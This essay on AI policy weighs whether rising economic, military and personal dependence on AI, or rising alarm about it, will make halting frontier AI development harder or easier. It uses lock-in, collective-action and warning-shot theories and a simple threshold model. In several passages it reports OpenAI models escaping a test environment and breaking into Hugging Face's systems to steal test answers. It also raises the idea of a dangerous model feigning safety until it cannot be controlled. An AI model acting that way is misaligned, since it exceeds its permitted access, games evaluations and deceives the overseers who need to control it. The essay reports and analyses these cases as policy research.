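# Growing dependence on AI and growing alarm about it: will stopping frontier AI become harder or easier?

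## What the question asks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. A small number of companies, mainly in the United States and China, do most of that work. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and lately some of the companies themselves have argued that the world should be able to stop it, or at least slow it down, if the models become too dangerous. It is unclear whether the world will be able to. As AI improves, firms, armies and ordinary people depend on it more, so stopping it would disrupt them more. But the models' power and the harm they can do also become easier to see, which gives people a stronger reason to want to stop.

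Whether stopping frontier AI gets harder or easier depends a good deal on what "stopping" means, and people use the word for quite different things.

### Halt, pause and slowdown

A halt is a binding stop to building more capable frontier models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed one in detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, could end in human extinction. Under their agreement, which the United States and China would lead, nobody could train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used in training. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and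 smaller ones would need neither. The limit is low enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model near the 2025 frontier that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

But a ceiling on computing power does not produce a halt by itself. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that better training data and algorithms would keep improving models under it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend held, a legal training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would match DeepSeek-R1 after about fifteen months. They therefore add a ban on research aimed at more capable general models, though they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Without that ban, the ceiling only slows progress.

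A pause is a halt that the people who impose it intend to end. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, quoted in *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, asked for at least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Finke notes that most proposals to limit AI expect the limits to end eventually, because broad restrictions also give up benefits. Even the MIRI agreement, which might last for decades, has possible conditions for lifting it, such as years of success in alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended). The difference between a pause and an open-ended halt is therefore blurry, and depends mostly on how long the signatories expect to wait.

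Reporters also fail to distinguish pausing from slowing. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote that it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Tech Newsday covered the post under the headline *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026), and SiliconANGLE under *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), but wanting the option to do either is weaker than calling for it. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies took a similar position in July, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

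A late halt is one that governments attempt once people widely rely on AI, or once AI nearly matches the best human AI researchers. These two conditions may arrive at different times. The second matters because AI systems could then do the research that produces more capable AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement. A commentary from Fudan University on Anthropic's position describes this as a threshold past which AI might improve faster than governing institutions can respond, so those institutions could lose the chance to intervene.

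### Stopping training and switching off services

Stopping the training of new models is less disruptive than switching off the ones people already use, and most proposals ask only for a stop to training. *What's in a Pause?*, a contribution to a 2023 debate on the subject, took it as widely agreed that nobody would withdraw current systems. Two events of 2026 illustrate the difference. In August OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research", but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on products for customers continued. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models,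 Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The disruption was still limited, because the company's other models stayed on.

A training halt would still be expensive. An investor's model in *Financial costs of an AI pause* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) estimates that a two-year pause beginning in 2028 would immediately cut the S&P 500 share index by 27.8%. The fall is 22.2% if a quarter of AI's near-term value needs new frontier training runs, and 31.2% if four-fifths does. The post describes some of its assumptions as "fairly arbitrary", including that economic growth would climb to 30% a year by 2040 without a pause, so the percentages deserve little trust. It is more believable that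 a training halt mostly destroys income that investors expect, while a shutdown takes away things that people are using today. *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* (Guthmann, 2026) lists what could continue without new frontier runs, including light fine-tuning, better software around the models and new company workflows. Guthmann reports having seen no great analysis of how much would be lost.

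The difference in disruption between halting training and switching off AI services may also shrink. Scher and colleagues write that controls have to cover a model's use, as well as further training, once somebody has trained one that could cause a catastrophe merely by running or one that can do much of the work of AI development. A late halt could then mean switching off services too.

### Dependence, worry and salience

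Dependence is the loss that firms, states and people would suffer if AI progress or AI services stopped. The most familiar losses are economic and include revenue, investment, jobs and growth. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, on the grounds that AI able to substitute for human labour would come to drive most innovation, so stopping it would nearly stop technological progress. This argument rests on growth models that may or may not hold. If they do, the economic loss from a halt keeps growing as long as AI improves.

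Military dependence is different because it is relative to what rivals have. Cheap drones and AI-assisted targeting changed the battlefield in Ukraine faster than any treaty could regulate, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. An army that gave up such tools alone would lose a great deal, but it might lose little if its rivals gave them up too and it could check that they had.

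There is also personal and administrative dependence, which is hard to express in money. According to a commentary from the National University of Singapore, AI is already deeply embedded in how policymakers do research, how regulators reason through technical questions and how the next generation of experts trains. A halt would therefore inconvenience some of the officials who would have to run it.

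Alarm needs a similar distinction, between worry and salience. Worry is what people report when a pollster asks whether AI concerns them. Salience is how much attention and political priority voters and ministers give the issue relative to others. A large majority can worry about something for years without it affecting how they vote. Finke finds public support for limiting AI plausible in the United States and Britain, where data exist. Scher and colleagues, writing some months earlier, saw no political will for their agreement. Both can be right, because worry puts pressure on a government only when it is salient.

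### Collingridge's dilemma

The tension between knowing about a technology's harms and being able to act on them is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard account of it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know that the effects will occur and still be able to change the technology. Collingridge's "dilemma of control" is that these conditions tend not to hold at the same time. Early on, change is easy but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

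Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today the harms are well known, but change is very hard because the car is entrenched. Other technologies have grown up around it and would have to change too. A law-review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, puts more weight on politics, since a mature technology has gathered groups with an interest in keeping it. Genus and Stirling find another obstacle in Collingridge's work, which is that competition between firms or states narrows the options anyone is willing to consider.

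*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not regard the dilemma as insurmountable. He advised favouring "corrigible" decisions, whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo, and being wary of projects with long lead times, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI seems to fit that advice poorly, because it needs thousands of expensive specialised chips.

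Croy has a good objection to it. Flexibility costs money, and how much of it to buy depends on how bad the mistakes are likely to be, which nobody is supposed to know at the start. Croy answers that knowledge comes by degrees, and that with most technologies people are somewhere between ignorance and hindsight. This seems right for AI. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. So the early difficulty with AI is more that informed people disagree about the harm than that nobody foresees it, and a visible accident may settle disagreements that forecasts cannot.

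The late side of the dilemma also has exceptions. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recalls that regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road and then cleaned them up, and it counts this kind of late correction as a qualified success. It works only where the damage builds gradually and can be reversed, and only if the regulator can keep up. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) applies the point about speed to frontier AI, arguing that if a system changes faster than the people responsible can understand and act, they may keep their formal authority but lose practical control.

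### A threshold model

In Collingridge's account, both knowledge and entrenchment come with the spread of a technology. With AI, rising capability drives much of both. A model that is good enough at finding software flaws to be worth paying for is also good enough to break into computers. According to Nolan, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models, including the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. The skill that caused the alarm was much the same as the one customers pay for. Showing that dependence or alarm is growing therefore does little to answer the question. The answer depends on which grows faster and which comes first.

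A very simple model makes this concrete. Let $C$ be the cost of stopping, and $B$ the benefit of stopping as the people who would have to decide perceive it. A halt happens as soon as $B$ exceeds $C$. Suppose that both grow exponentially from starting values $C_0$ and $B_0$, with $C$ doubling every $d_C$ years and $B$ every $d_B$ years. If the cost starts higher but the benefit doubles faster, they cross at

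$$t^* = \frac{\log_2 (C_0/B_0)}{1/d_B - 1/d_C}$$

The numbers below are invented. Cost starts at 10 and doubles every two years, and perceived benefit starts at 2 and doubles every year.

| Year | Cost of stopping | Perceived benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 8 |
| 4 | 40 | 32 |
| about 4.6 | 50 | 50 |
| 6 | 80 | 128 |

The benefit overtakes the cost after about 4.6 years. If the cost also doubles every year, it stays at five times the benefit and no halt happens, however alarmed people become. If a halt is feasible only until year 4, the benefit overtakes the cost about eight months too late.

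The result is very sensitive to the growth rates. If perceived benefit doubles every eighteen months instead of every twelve, the crossing moves from 4.6 years to almost 14. Sudden jumps in perceived benefit also affect the result. Suppose that a warning shot, meaning a harmful or alarming AI event short of catastrophe, doubles the perceived benefit at year 3, from 16 to 32. The benefit immediately exceeds the cost of about 28, but drops back below it if the alarm fades within a few months.

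This simplifies real decisions. Many governments and companies would have to decide, and a halt would often burden different people from those it protects. $B$ also depends on salience, so it can stay low even when both worry and the true danger are high. Perhaps the biggest simplification is treating $B$ and $C$ as independent. A frightening demonstration of AI's abilities may raise both the perceived benefit of stopping, $B$, and $C$, because a government now has more to lose if a rival carries on.

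Some people expect growing dependence on AI to make a halt less likely with every year of delay, because what society would lose by stopping will grow at least as fast as the perceived benefit of stopping. Others expect visible capabilities and harms to raise that perceived benefit faster, probably in jumps, until governments act. A third group expects states that see how powerful AI has become to speed up, for fear that a rival will develop more powerful AI first.

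## The case that growing dependence makes a late halt unlikely

People who think growing dependence makes a late halt unlikely usually point first to the growing wealth of AI companies. *Stop AI now*, a 2026 post by a supporter of a halt, warns that stopping gets harder every day because "AI companies get richer". Richer companies can lobby more, and a halt would destroy more of what they and their investors own.

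In the threshold model above, a halt still happens if the perceived benefit of stopping rises faster than the cost, so a rising cost alone doesn't prove that a late halt is unlikely. The more ambitious versions of this view therefore add a much bigger claim, that dependence also weakens the people who would want to stop or makes governments less inclined to listen to them.

### Investment in models that do not exist yet

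Frontier companies and their suppliers spend heavily on data centres and expect to repay investors from future models' earnings. A halt would immediately cut the value of everything built for those models. People could easily see the losses and blame the government for them, but nobody could point to any disaster it had prevented. As investment grows, so do the losses a government would be blamed for.

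Shortly after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres, Anton Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* (2026) argued against a pause. Leicht, who works on international AI policy, expects such a ban to crash the AI market. He also writes that the present course of AI depends on investments continuing to pay off, which makes the industry fragile as well as powerful. If investors lost confidence, frontier AI could slow down without any government deciding to slow it. Heavy investment therefore makes a deliberate halt harder but doesn't guarantee continued progress.

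### Increasing returns to adoption

The economist W. Brian Arthur studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them. The best-known version is Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, and a working paper, Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, sets out an early form of the model. Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks whichever technology pays better at that moment and keeps it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. For a buyer who prefers B, the payoffs are

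$$\text{A: } a + s\,n_A \qquad \text{B: } b + s\,n_B$$

where $b$ is larger than $a$, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of earlier adopters, and $s$ is how much each earlier adoption adds to the payoff. This buyer picks A anyway once

$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b-a}{s}$$

From then on everybody picks A, and its advantage grows by $s$ with every new adopter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $b$ exceeds $a$ by 10 and $s$ is 0.5. Buyers who prefer B switch to A once A is more than 20 adopters ahead. When A is 100 ahead, it would take a tax on A of more than 40 to bring them back. When A is 200 ahead, the tax would have to exceed 90.

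Arthur calls this lock-in and gives the QWERTY keyboard as an example. Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to stop the typing bars from jamming. Employers bought the machines, typists learned the layout and teachers taught it, so people kept using it after jamming was no longer a problem.

In the case of AI, A is doing a job with AI and B is doing it with people and ordinary software. As more firms choose AI, the tools improve, suppliers build their own systems around them and new employees arrive knowing how to use them. Arthur finds that rational expectations about what later adopters will choose can make lock-in worse, so a firm that expects everyone to switch to AI may do so before switching is profitable.

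Arthur's lock-in is weaker than the kind at issue here, in which a halt is no longer feasible even for a government that wants one. His model deals with small taxes and subsidies. Arthur says in the working paper that a large enough subsidy to the losing technology would still drive out the winner, and a binding halt is a very large intervention. He also notes that if the gains from adoption level off, the two technologies may share the market. The model does support the claim that mild measures stop working fairly early, which leaves a government with drastic ones that cost more as adoption spreads.

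### Concentrated losses and thinly spread gains

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) explains why small groups with a lot at stake so often defeat much larger ones. A policy that benefits a whole group also benefits the members who did nothing to bring it about, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. One person's contribution makes no noticeable difference in a group of millions, but when the group is a few large firms, a single firm's share of the gain may be bigger than the whole cost of lobbying.

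Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a halt would cost five companies $100 billion each, and that $1 billion of lobbying would defeat it. Any one of the companies would profit from paying for all the lobbying itself. If 300 million people each valued the halt at $2,000, they would have more at stake in total, $600 billion against the companies' $500 billion. But no one person's donation could change the result, so most would give nothing.

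Frontier AI fits this pattern well, since a few companies do most of the development. The safety that a halt might bring is spread very thinly, because it would also go to foreigners and to people not yet born, and the unborn cannot lobby.

Even so, Olson would not predict that the companies always win. An industry usually gets its way on matters that are especially important to it, such as a tariff or a tax loophole, where nobody else is organised. It is "less formidable" on questions that divide a whole nation, because it must then take on organised labour and other large groups. Olson's evidence is that American business as a whole failed to stop progressive taxation and welfare legislation, even while particular industries won favours. A reporting rule for AI developers looks like a tariff in this respect, but a halt would be one of the biggest questions in politics, so the companies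 would have less of an advantage.

Growing dependence could restore some of that advantage by giving banks, hospitals and software firms their own reasons to oppose a halt. But the coalition would then be larger and looser, and by Olson's reasoning would have some of the same trouble organising as the public does.

### Skills, armies and tax revenue

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment". Once people expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it and firms have less reason to train staff for it. The skills start to disappear before AI can do the work, and their loss makes automation more necessary.

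This could make even a halt limited to training disruptive. Hospitals might train fewer radiologists because they expect models to read scans unaided in five years. If a halt came in the third year, they would have too few radiologists and would not have the models they were counting on. It is hard to know how common such gaps would be, since Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives. In many jobs, people could probably regain lost skills within a few years.

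Armies have a similar problem, made worse by military rivalry. Kulveit and colleagues expect states that rely on humans for defence to fall behind states that hand more power to AI systems. An army reorganised around AI would take a long time to change back, and it would also worry about a rival's next model. Like other kinds of military dependence, this is mostly an obstacle to one country halting alone.

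Governments may also come to depend on tax revenue from AI companies. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect states to rely less on income taxes and more on taxes from these companies, much as some states now rely on oil. They put oil at about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A finance ministry in that position would be reluctant to shut down its main source of income, whichever party was in power. But governments were still far from this kind of dependence in 2022, when all corporate taxes together made up only 11.5% of revenue in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states.

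### When institutions no longer need people

The mechanisms above mostly make stopping more disruptive. *Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse* add that public opinion may come to matter less.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, governments and markets serve people fairly well today partly because they need people in order to function. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour. States need workers to tax and soldiers to fight, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. If AI does most of this work, people will still have their votes but lose the leverage they had from being needed. The companies that replaced them will also have more money to influence policy and opinion.

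Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may notice their growing dependence on AI and still fail to stop it, because a remedy in one area can cause trouble in another. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their incomes to AI, they come to depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. The threshold model counts the benefit of stopping only as decision-makers perceive it. If decision-makers no longer need the public, the public can become very alarmed without much effect.

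Drago and Laine support a similar argument with the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse for their citizens than countries with more varied economies. A government funded by oil gains little from educating people or making them productive. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse in this respect because it doesn't run out as oil does, so governments would lack that reason to develop the rest of the economy.

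The evidence from oil states is more mixed than this suggests. *The Intelligence Curse* itself quotes a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per head. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt. Norway, by contrast, did well because it was already a stable democracy with a competent civil service when it found oil.

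Drago and Laine reply that surveillance and autonomous drones would make revolt less of a threat. That seems plausible for autocracies, but many of the countries adopting AI are established democracies, whose starting point is closer to Norway's than to Equatorial Guinea's.

These accounts have a more basic weakness as predictions of whether anyone will stop AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. If so, they describe what would follow if nobody stopped AI and cannot show that nobody will. They do give a reason to think that the public might lose its present power to force a halt once most people's labour is no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues believe it is still possible to intervene.

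### Dickens on pausing at human level

The most direct recent argument for this view is Michael Dickens (2026), *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, which builds on Katja Grace's *AI pause the case for ASAP*. Dickens is answering people who would rather pause later, when AI is dangerous enough to justify it and capable enough to help with safety research. "Human-level" here means AI that can do most jobs as well as or better than skilled humans. Dickens gives four reasons why a pause at that point would be harder:

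- **Money.** Human-level AI would be so valuable that the temptation to continue would be intense, and industry lobbyists would fight a pause hard.
- **Enforcement.** AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up work on capabilities, and probably by more, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. Research that once took a team of PhDs might then take one person in a garage with the latest model, whom regulators would struggle to find.
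- **Judgement under pressure.** Some people want a responsible company to stay in front and then use up its lead on safety work at the last minute. But stopping means a certain loss of profit, perhaps with somebody else causing the disaster anyway, while continuing means only a possible catastrophe. Dickens does not expect developers to weigh the risks rationally in that position.
- **Unpredictability.** A cheap, fast and endlessly copyable substitute for human labour would change society so much that a plan to pause afterwards might no longer make sense.

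Only the argument about money concerns dependence itself. The enforcement problem may be more serious, because it could prevent a halt even if a government had public support and was willing to pay for it. How serious it is depends on how much computing power dangerous research would need. Leicht points out that frontier AI currently requires huge data centres, which governments can track, and enforcement would become a decisive obstacle only once a person could realistically do such research in a garage.

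The worry about judgement is sound, but it also applies now. Dickens says developers always face this choice, so it gets harder only as the profits at stake grow. Unpredictability seems able to help a halt as well as hinder it, since an upheaval could make a halt politically possible when nobody would have considered one before.

However, Dickens also argues that the public already dislikes AI and will dislike it much more if it starts taking people's jobs. The resulting political pressure might outweigh the economic incentive to continue. Dickens hopes so, but does not want to rely on it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests one reason for caution, since people who lose their jobs to AI can still vote but can no longer strike. Public anger would therefore have far more force if it came while most people were still working.

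A footnote to the post adds that by the time anyone has built the political support and policies needed for a pause, "ASAP" may already mean "at human level". In that case, the easier, earlier pause that Dickens prefers would never have been available. Guthmann notes in a comment that nobody had discussed how a stock-market listing would affect the difficulty of pausing. A listing would presumably make pausing harder, because many more people would own shares that a pause would devalue.

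### The electricity comparison

*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* makes a similar forecast to argue against pausing. A common position is to favour technology and economic growth in general but make an exception for AI. According to the post, this will sound less and less credible as AI accounts for more of the growth. If AI that can replace human labour raises growth rates tenfold, as the post says simple models predict, the exception would cover nearly all growth. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years, and at 20% it doubles in less than four, so each year of pause would forgo a great deal of growth.

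The earlier comparison with pausing electricity in 1880 illustrates this, though it is more useful for judging when a halt is feasible than whether one is wise. In 1880 almost nobody had electric light at home. A ban would have taken away little that people would have noticed, though their grandchildren would have lost an enormous amount. Fifty years later, a ban would have been close to unthinkable in any industrial city. So if AI resembles electricity, an early halt is politically easy even when it is economically terrible, which is roughly what Dickens would expect.

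But the forecast is about what people will find persuasive, not whether the exception is justified. Somebody who thinks AI might kill everyone can accept a long period without growth to avoid that, however much of the growth would have come from AI. And not everyone expects the exception to lose support. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an earlier post, observed that demands for strict regulation had become common as AI improved, and inferred that further progress would bring more.

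### Reliance on today's models and on the next

One reply is that people rely on the models they already have, and most proposals would leave those running. This reply will be just as strong in 2030, when people will rely on the models of 2030, because a halt to training would leave those running too.

A commenter on *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* took this further, predicting that economic growth would still rise above 5% a year if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, because firms would go on adapting it to uses such as robotics. The post's author was very sceptical. Many proposals for a pause would restrict the supply of chips, which developers also need to train robots, partly because much of the training data is generated in simulation. Both sides offer only forecasts of how much growth would remain after a halt.

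The reply removes a good part of the argument from dependence, since switching costs and lost skills matter mainly if somebody turns the services off. That could still happen in the situation described earlier, where a model is so dangerous or so good at AI research that controls have to cover its use. The services might also fail even if nobody banned them. Responding to *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, Leicht grants that existing computers could probably keep running AI at its current level, but doubts that the present financial and corporate structure would survive. A company that sets its prices expecting rapid growth might go bankrupt without it. A government could presumably rescue the service, at a further cost.

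Investors, workers and armies can rely on AI models that have not been built yet. Even if a halt left today's services running, investors would lose the income they expected from future models, workers would lack skills they had neglected because they expected those models, and armies would fear rivals that kept developing AI.

### High cost has not always prevented a stop

The other reply is that governments sometimes accept enormous costs, as many did in 2020 when they closed large parts of their economies to slow the spread of COVID-19. Leicht, who opposes a pause, writes that shutting down the supply chain for frontier AI would be costly but "not strictly speaking impossible". Arthur's theory also allows that a large enough intervention can dislodge an entrenched technology, and Olson's that an industry can lose a national argument. None of the mechanisms in this section makes a halt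 too costly for any government to accept, unless the public has already lost its influence.

Still, a halt to AI would be harder to ask for than a lockdown. In 2020 ministers could count the deaths, expect the restrictions to end, and partly protect their own citizens by acting alone. To halt AI, governments would have to persuade people to give up visible benefits, perhaps for decades, because of a harm that might not have happened yet. They would also need other countries to agree. Leicht argues that a single state that refused could become the new centre of AI development, and that American politicians would probably pass a domestic moratorium first and leave a treaty for later.

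The economic cost of a halt would also make it harder to sustain. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to get around a restriction grows with the value it gives up. A government that imposed a halt would have to keep enforcing it as better chips and algorithms made cheating cheaper. The halt would also have to last through elections in which the government's opponents could promise voters the growth they were missing.

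## The case that visible capabilities and harms make a late halt easier

A halt could become easier even if its drawbacks grow every year. In the threshold model, the perceived benefit of stopping only has to grow faster than the drawbacks, and it might for several reasons. Once AI has done something dangerous in public, people can see the danger for themselves. Workers who lose their jobs to AI have a reason to oppose it even if they never think about human extinction. Political leaders may start to see AI as a threat to themselves. And once AI can do useful safety research, each month of a pause would improve safety more than it would today, so the best time to stop might also be when people most want to.

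These reasons do not all support the same conclusion. A late halt could be easier to justify, because there is better evidence for it. Governments could be more likely to attempt one, because more voters and leaders want it. Or an attempt could be more likely to succeed, meaning that frontier development stops and stays stopped. Any of these can be true without the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments have a 5% chance of attempting a halt this year and a 60% chance of succeeding if they do. Five years later, stronger evidence has alarmed them enough to raise the chance of an attempt to 40%, but dangerous research has become so easy to hide that an attempt has only a 5% chance of success. The overall chance of a successful halt has fallen from 3% to 2%.

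In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic, similarly distinguishes "risk evaluation", the ability to track and forecast danger, from "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Frightening incidents improve risk evaluation, but they improve capability restraint only if somebody uses the alarm to build the means of stopping.

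### From forecasts to demonstrations

According to *Preparing for a warning shot*, a useful warning before AI gets out of control now looks more likely than early arguments about AI safety often assumed, partly because AI's abilities have turned out to be so uneven. For example, a model can be capable of breaking into a company's systems but not of avoiding detection.

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 affected people who had not been pressing for restraint. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a leading proponent of faster AI development. Altman called the breach the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and later said the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

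Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also changed position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a few months of very fast progress convinced him that developers had to slow down as well as invest in safety. He had warned about the risks for years, but now thought they called for a different remedy. He still opposed a halt, and at the end of November he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", in a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes and disputes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Amodei's reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

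Demonstrations seem to make restraint easier to justify, but they may settle less than people expect. The essayist Gwern complains that "warning shot" is circular in practice, because people use it to mean whatever event would convince them. Someone who calls AI deception purely theoretical may promise to take it seriously once a model deceives people without doing real harm, and then dismiss the incident when it happens because it did no real harm. Unless people agree beforehand on what would count as evidence, each incident starts a new argument about what it means.

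### Job losses as a source of opposition

Accidents are an unreliable way to build support for a halt. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have suggested that people worried about extinction might do better to let AI accidents happen and use them to win a ban than to prevent them. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, object to this on ethical grounds and doubt that it would work. If AI killed a few people, the companies that profit from it could call the deaths a technical glitch and promise to fix it. If AI came close to killing everyone, it might be too late to control it. To help win a ban, an accident would have to be serious but not irreparable. There might never be one, because a dangerous model could pretend to be safe until it was too powerful to control.

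Sterri and Skjelbred expect unemployment to generate more opposition, because it is hard to dismiss as a glitch and affects people who would never join a campaign about extinction. They think unions would lead the opposition, perhaps with support from small businesses and employers' organisations that also stood to lose from rapid automation. Labour movements have members in many countries, which matters because a ban would have to be international.

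One of their mechanisms is "anticipatory helplessness", in which workers see no point in retraining because they expect AI to take the next job too. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar mechanism, "anticipatory disinvestment", but with the opposite political effect. The loss of skills makes a halt more disruptive, but it may also make workers angry enough to demand one.

But displacement would have to happen quickly to have this effect. If it is gradual, new kinds of work appear, governments can calm discontent with small concessions, and workers who lose their jobs may blame themselves for failing to keep up. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that supporters of a ban might for a time oppose measures that slow automation or soften its effects. They admit that this is ethically dubious. Supporters who had done nothing to prevent automation would also have trouble leading a revolt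 against it. And mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, which would make an international agreement harder to reach.

Dangerous models might also exist well before businesses have automated enough jobs to cause a backlash. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors will not keep paying for more capable models unless products are earning money, so automation should come first. This argument is weakened by the fact that investors are already paying for data centres because they expect models that do not exist yet. Sterri and Skjelbred also note that businesses have adopted AI quite slowly so far, which is what one would expect if the backlash were going to come late.

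Workers angry about AI might not ask for a halt to training, because a halt would leave today's models running and would not give anybody's job back. People who have already lost work to AI might prefer a tax on it or a ban on using it in their profession. A halt would do more for people who still have jobs but expect to lose them to the next model. Job losses therefore make some government action against AI more likely, but that action might leave frontier development alone.

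### Whether leaders will fear for themselves

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and founder of Evitable, a non-profit that educates the public about AI's risks, published *Warning Shots: A Theory* in the newsletter The Real AI in August 2026. Krueger thinks many people are mistaken to assume that governments will do nothing about AI until it causes a disaster like Chernobyl or the attacks of September 11. Some have told him that they hope for such a disaster, a hope he finds grim.

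Part of the argument is that concern is already growing without a disaster. Krueger has watched it grow for more than fifteen years, and very fast since the start of 2026. On this view, people care about the danger, but many are not paying attention or do not understand the situation. If so, smaller incidents and public statements can raise much of the concern that others expect a catastrophe to raise. One example came a few weeks later, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the post announcing this had 170 million views.

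Krueger's new theory is that politicians would treat AI as they treat a possible war with a rival power if they understood that the first AI disaster could kill them. With most dangers, they could wait for a disaster and act once the public was outraged, because their own lives were not clearly at risk. But a single AI incident could kill everyone, and there might be no smaller one first. Krueger's best comparison is with nuclear weapons, whose destructive power governments grasped before anyone had detonated one. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both at least professed to want complete nuclear disarmament.

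The comparison is good evidence that leaders can take a danger seriously before they see it, but much weaker evidence that they will hold back. The American government responded to the danger of an atomic bomb by building one, and the disarmament proposals came after Hiroshima.

A commenter on the post objected that most people's beliefs are emotional and change when "something visceral happens". The commenter argued that people find it hard to learn from history and harder to learn from abstract predictions, so a real threat to leaders isn't enough unless they feel it. The commenter suggested that vivid scenarios, films or even a video game might make them feel it without a disaster.

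This objection seems largely right, but it refutes less of Krueger's view than it might appear to. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, which argues that people tend not to act without a warning shot, gives its author's own health as an example. The author had known for some time that an unhealthy habit was risky, but changed it only after a routine blood test gave a bad result. A bad measurement was enough to prompt the change, without a heart attack, but it was a measurement of the author's own body. Altman likewise felt the Hugging Face breach viscerally although it killed nobody, but his own company's models had carried it out. A minister reading about the same breach in a newspaper might feel very little.

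Fear for themselves could also push leaders to continue developing AI. A commenter on Krueger's *On the political feasibility of stopping AI* thinks that American leaders see a choice between gambling on AI, which might keep them in power for good, and losing for certain to China, to populists or to slow decline. Krueger's argument holds only if leaders believe that superintelligence would probably kill them whoever built it.

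Another commenter, who had just visited congressional offices in Washington, was more hopeful. The commenter thought most politicians do not want to risk superintelligence either, but are afraid to be the first to say so. Politicians can see from public concern that voters would support them, and each one who speaks makes it safer for the next. This would explain how rapid action could follow years of silence.

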